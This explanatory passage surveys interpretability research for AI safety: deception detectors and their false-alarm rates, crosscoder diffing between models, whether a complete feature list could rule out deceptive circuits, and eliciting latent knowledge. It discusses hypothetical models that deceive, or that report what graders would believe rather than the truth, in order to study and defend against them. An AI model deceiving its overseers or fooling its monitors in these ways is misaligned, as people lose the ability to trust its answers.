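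The best method had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it used unlabelled test examples, which gave it an advantage. No method worked well on every model and task. Even a detector with an AUROC of about 0.94 could raise many false alarms. It might catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly flag 9% of normal ones. If 100 of 100,000 cases were bad, it would raise 80 correct alarms and about 9,000 false ones.

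An alarm can also have a harmless cause, such as an unfamiliar name. Detection was easier on most tasks when each behaviour had only one name, and Johnston and colleagues suspect this was because the unfamiliar name revealed the answer.

Researchers can also compare features before and after training, or between two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of a crosscoder's dictionary for each of two models. Without having to specify political bias in advance, they found a latent in Qwen that makes its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.

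In a simulation where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the true differences, this design found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false ones. Some of the false ones matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that interpretability scores could identify these, and they kept only interpretable latents when they compared the methods on real models. This filter removes artefacts, but it would also remove a real difference that nobody could name. Retraining and comparisons with matched random directions would be safer.

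*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders can miss subtle changes in a model after it is trained on a narrow task, so finding no new latents doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

The bigger difficulty is interpreting changes in an unnamed latent. If one becomes twice as active after training, that alone doesn't show whether the model has become more careful or more manipulative. Researchers can check whether the latent is linked to known outcomes. One that is active in 60 of 80 recorded cases of deception and in 1% of ordinary conversations would be a useful warning sign, even if nobody knew what it represented. But this works only for harms that people have already recognised and recorded.

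### Could a complete list of features make a model safe?

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a more ambitious plan to list every feature in a model. Researchers might then be able to show that no circuit built from those features carries out deliberate deception on any input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some of the inputs a model could receive. The list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Olah calls this kind of goal a "north star" for research and warns that it has a significant chance of failing.

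Unnamed features make it harder to show that a model is safe, because a claim about all its circuits has to cover all its features. Checking 990,000 features out of a million doesn't show that the model is 99% safe, since dangerous behaviour could depend on the other 10,000. Researchers could switch those 10,000 off to test whether the model's performance depends on them, but that wouldn't show whether they are safe.

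*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that a dictionary of features may omit important ones, contain entries that can be split further, or fail to reflect how the model computes its answers.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that even a complete list of a network's features might not be enough to explain it. Some features make sense only as part of a larger process, such as a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A system can also behave in a certain way without having a feature for that behaviour. AlphaZero may prefer a move for reasons that come from a long search and aren't recorded anywhere in its network. A bacterium acts as if it had the goal of reproducing, but it probably doesn't represent that goal. A model's deception could likewise come from many small habits rather than from a feature for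 deception.

According to the post, features can help researchers find examples of worrying behaviour, but a list should not be treated as a guarantee. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

### Asking about something people can't check

Researchers may not need to understand every feature if they can get the network to answer one important question truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief could steal the diamond and make the camera show a fake image. To predict that image, the system would have to represent the tampering somehow, even though people watching the video couldn't see it.

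The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those: a direct translator, which answers from what the system represents about the room, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when people need the reporter.

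A direct translator is harder to build if the system's categories don't match ours, a problem that Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. In a simple case, the system represents what is at every point in space but has no feature for "the diamond's location", and the reporter could search the points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about messy cases, in which the system's features don't correspond to anything people would recognise as an abstraction. Answering even a plain question would then require translating from features that nobody can name. Text from a natural language autoencoder wouldn't solve this problem, because it can be fluent but false.

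Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a translator doesn't need a model of human reasoning. But as the system's own categories become more numerous and less familiar, translating them could become more complicated than simulating a person. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that these methods could fail, not that they usually would.

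Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove part of this concern. They call an answer y honest if it is the one the system considers most probable:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other answer y′

where P is the system's own probability. Suppose the people or tools that grade its answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference between equally capable systems, it may produce one that predicts the grader's verdict instead of an honest one. If the grader makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will copy the grader.

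The proof doesn't show how often the first kind of failure would happen, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. It also assumes that people and the system use the same variables. If they don't, the system's model may have no Y for the definition to apply to. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case.

A model trained on human text may not learn human concepts in a way that lets people simply ask about them. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that such a model has more reason to learn how people decide whether something is a tree, including how a good fake fools them, than to learn what is actually a tree. According to the post, asking is more likely to work if real trees are also a useful category in the model's own picture of the world, as Wentworth's view of natural abstractions would suggest.

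Commenters also reply that the human version of a concept may be good enough for a helpful assistant that isn't pushed to extremes. Another reply is that a model that acts in the real world, and that people reward for results, would have to connect human words to real things. The post's author answers that the person giving the reward could still mistake a papier-mâché tree for a real one.

Researchers can catch some human simulators by staging thefts that fool the main camera but not a hidden second one. A reporter fails this test if it still labels the diamond as safe. One that passes may be a direct translator, or it may have learned to predict what someone with access to both cameras would believe.
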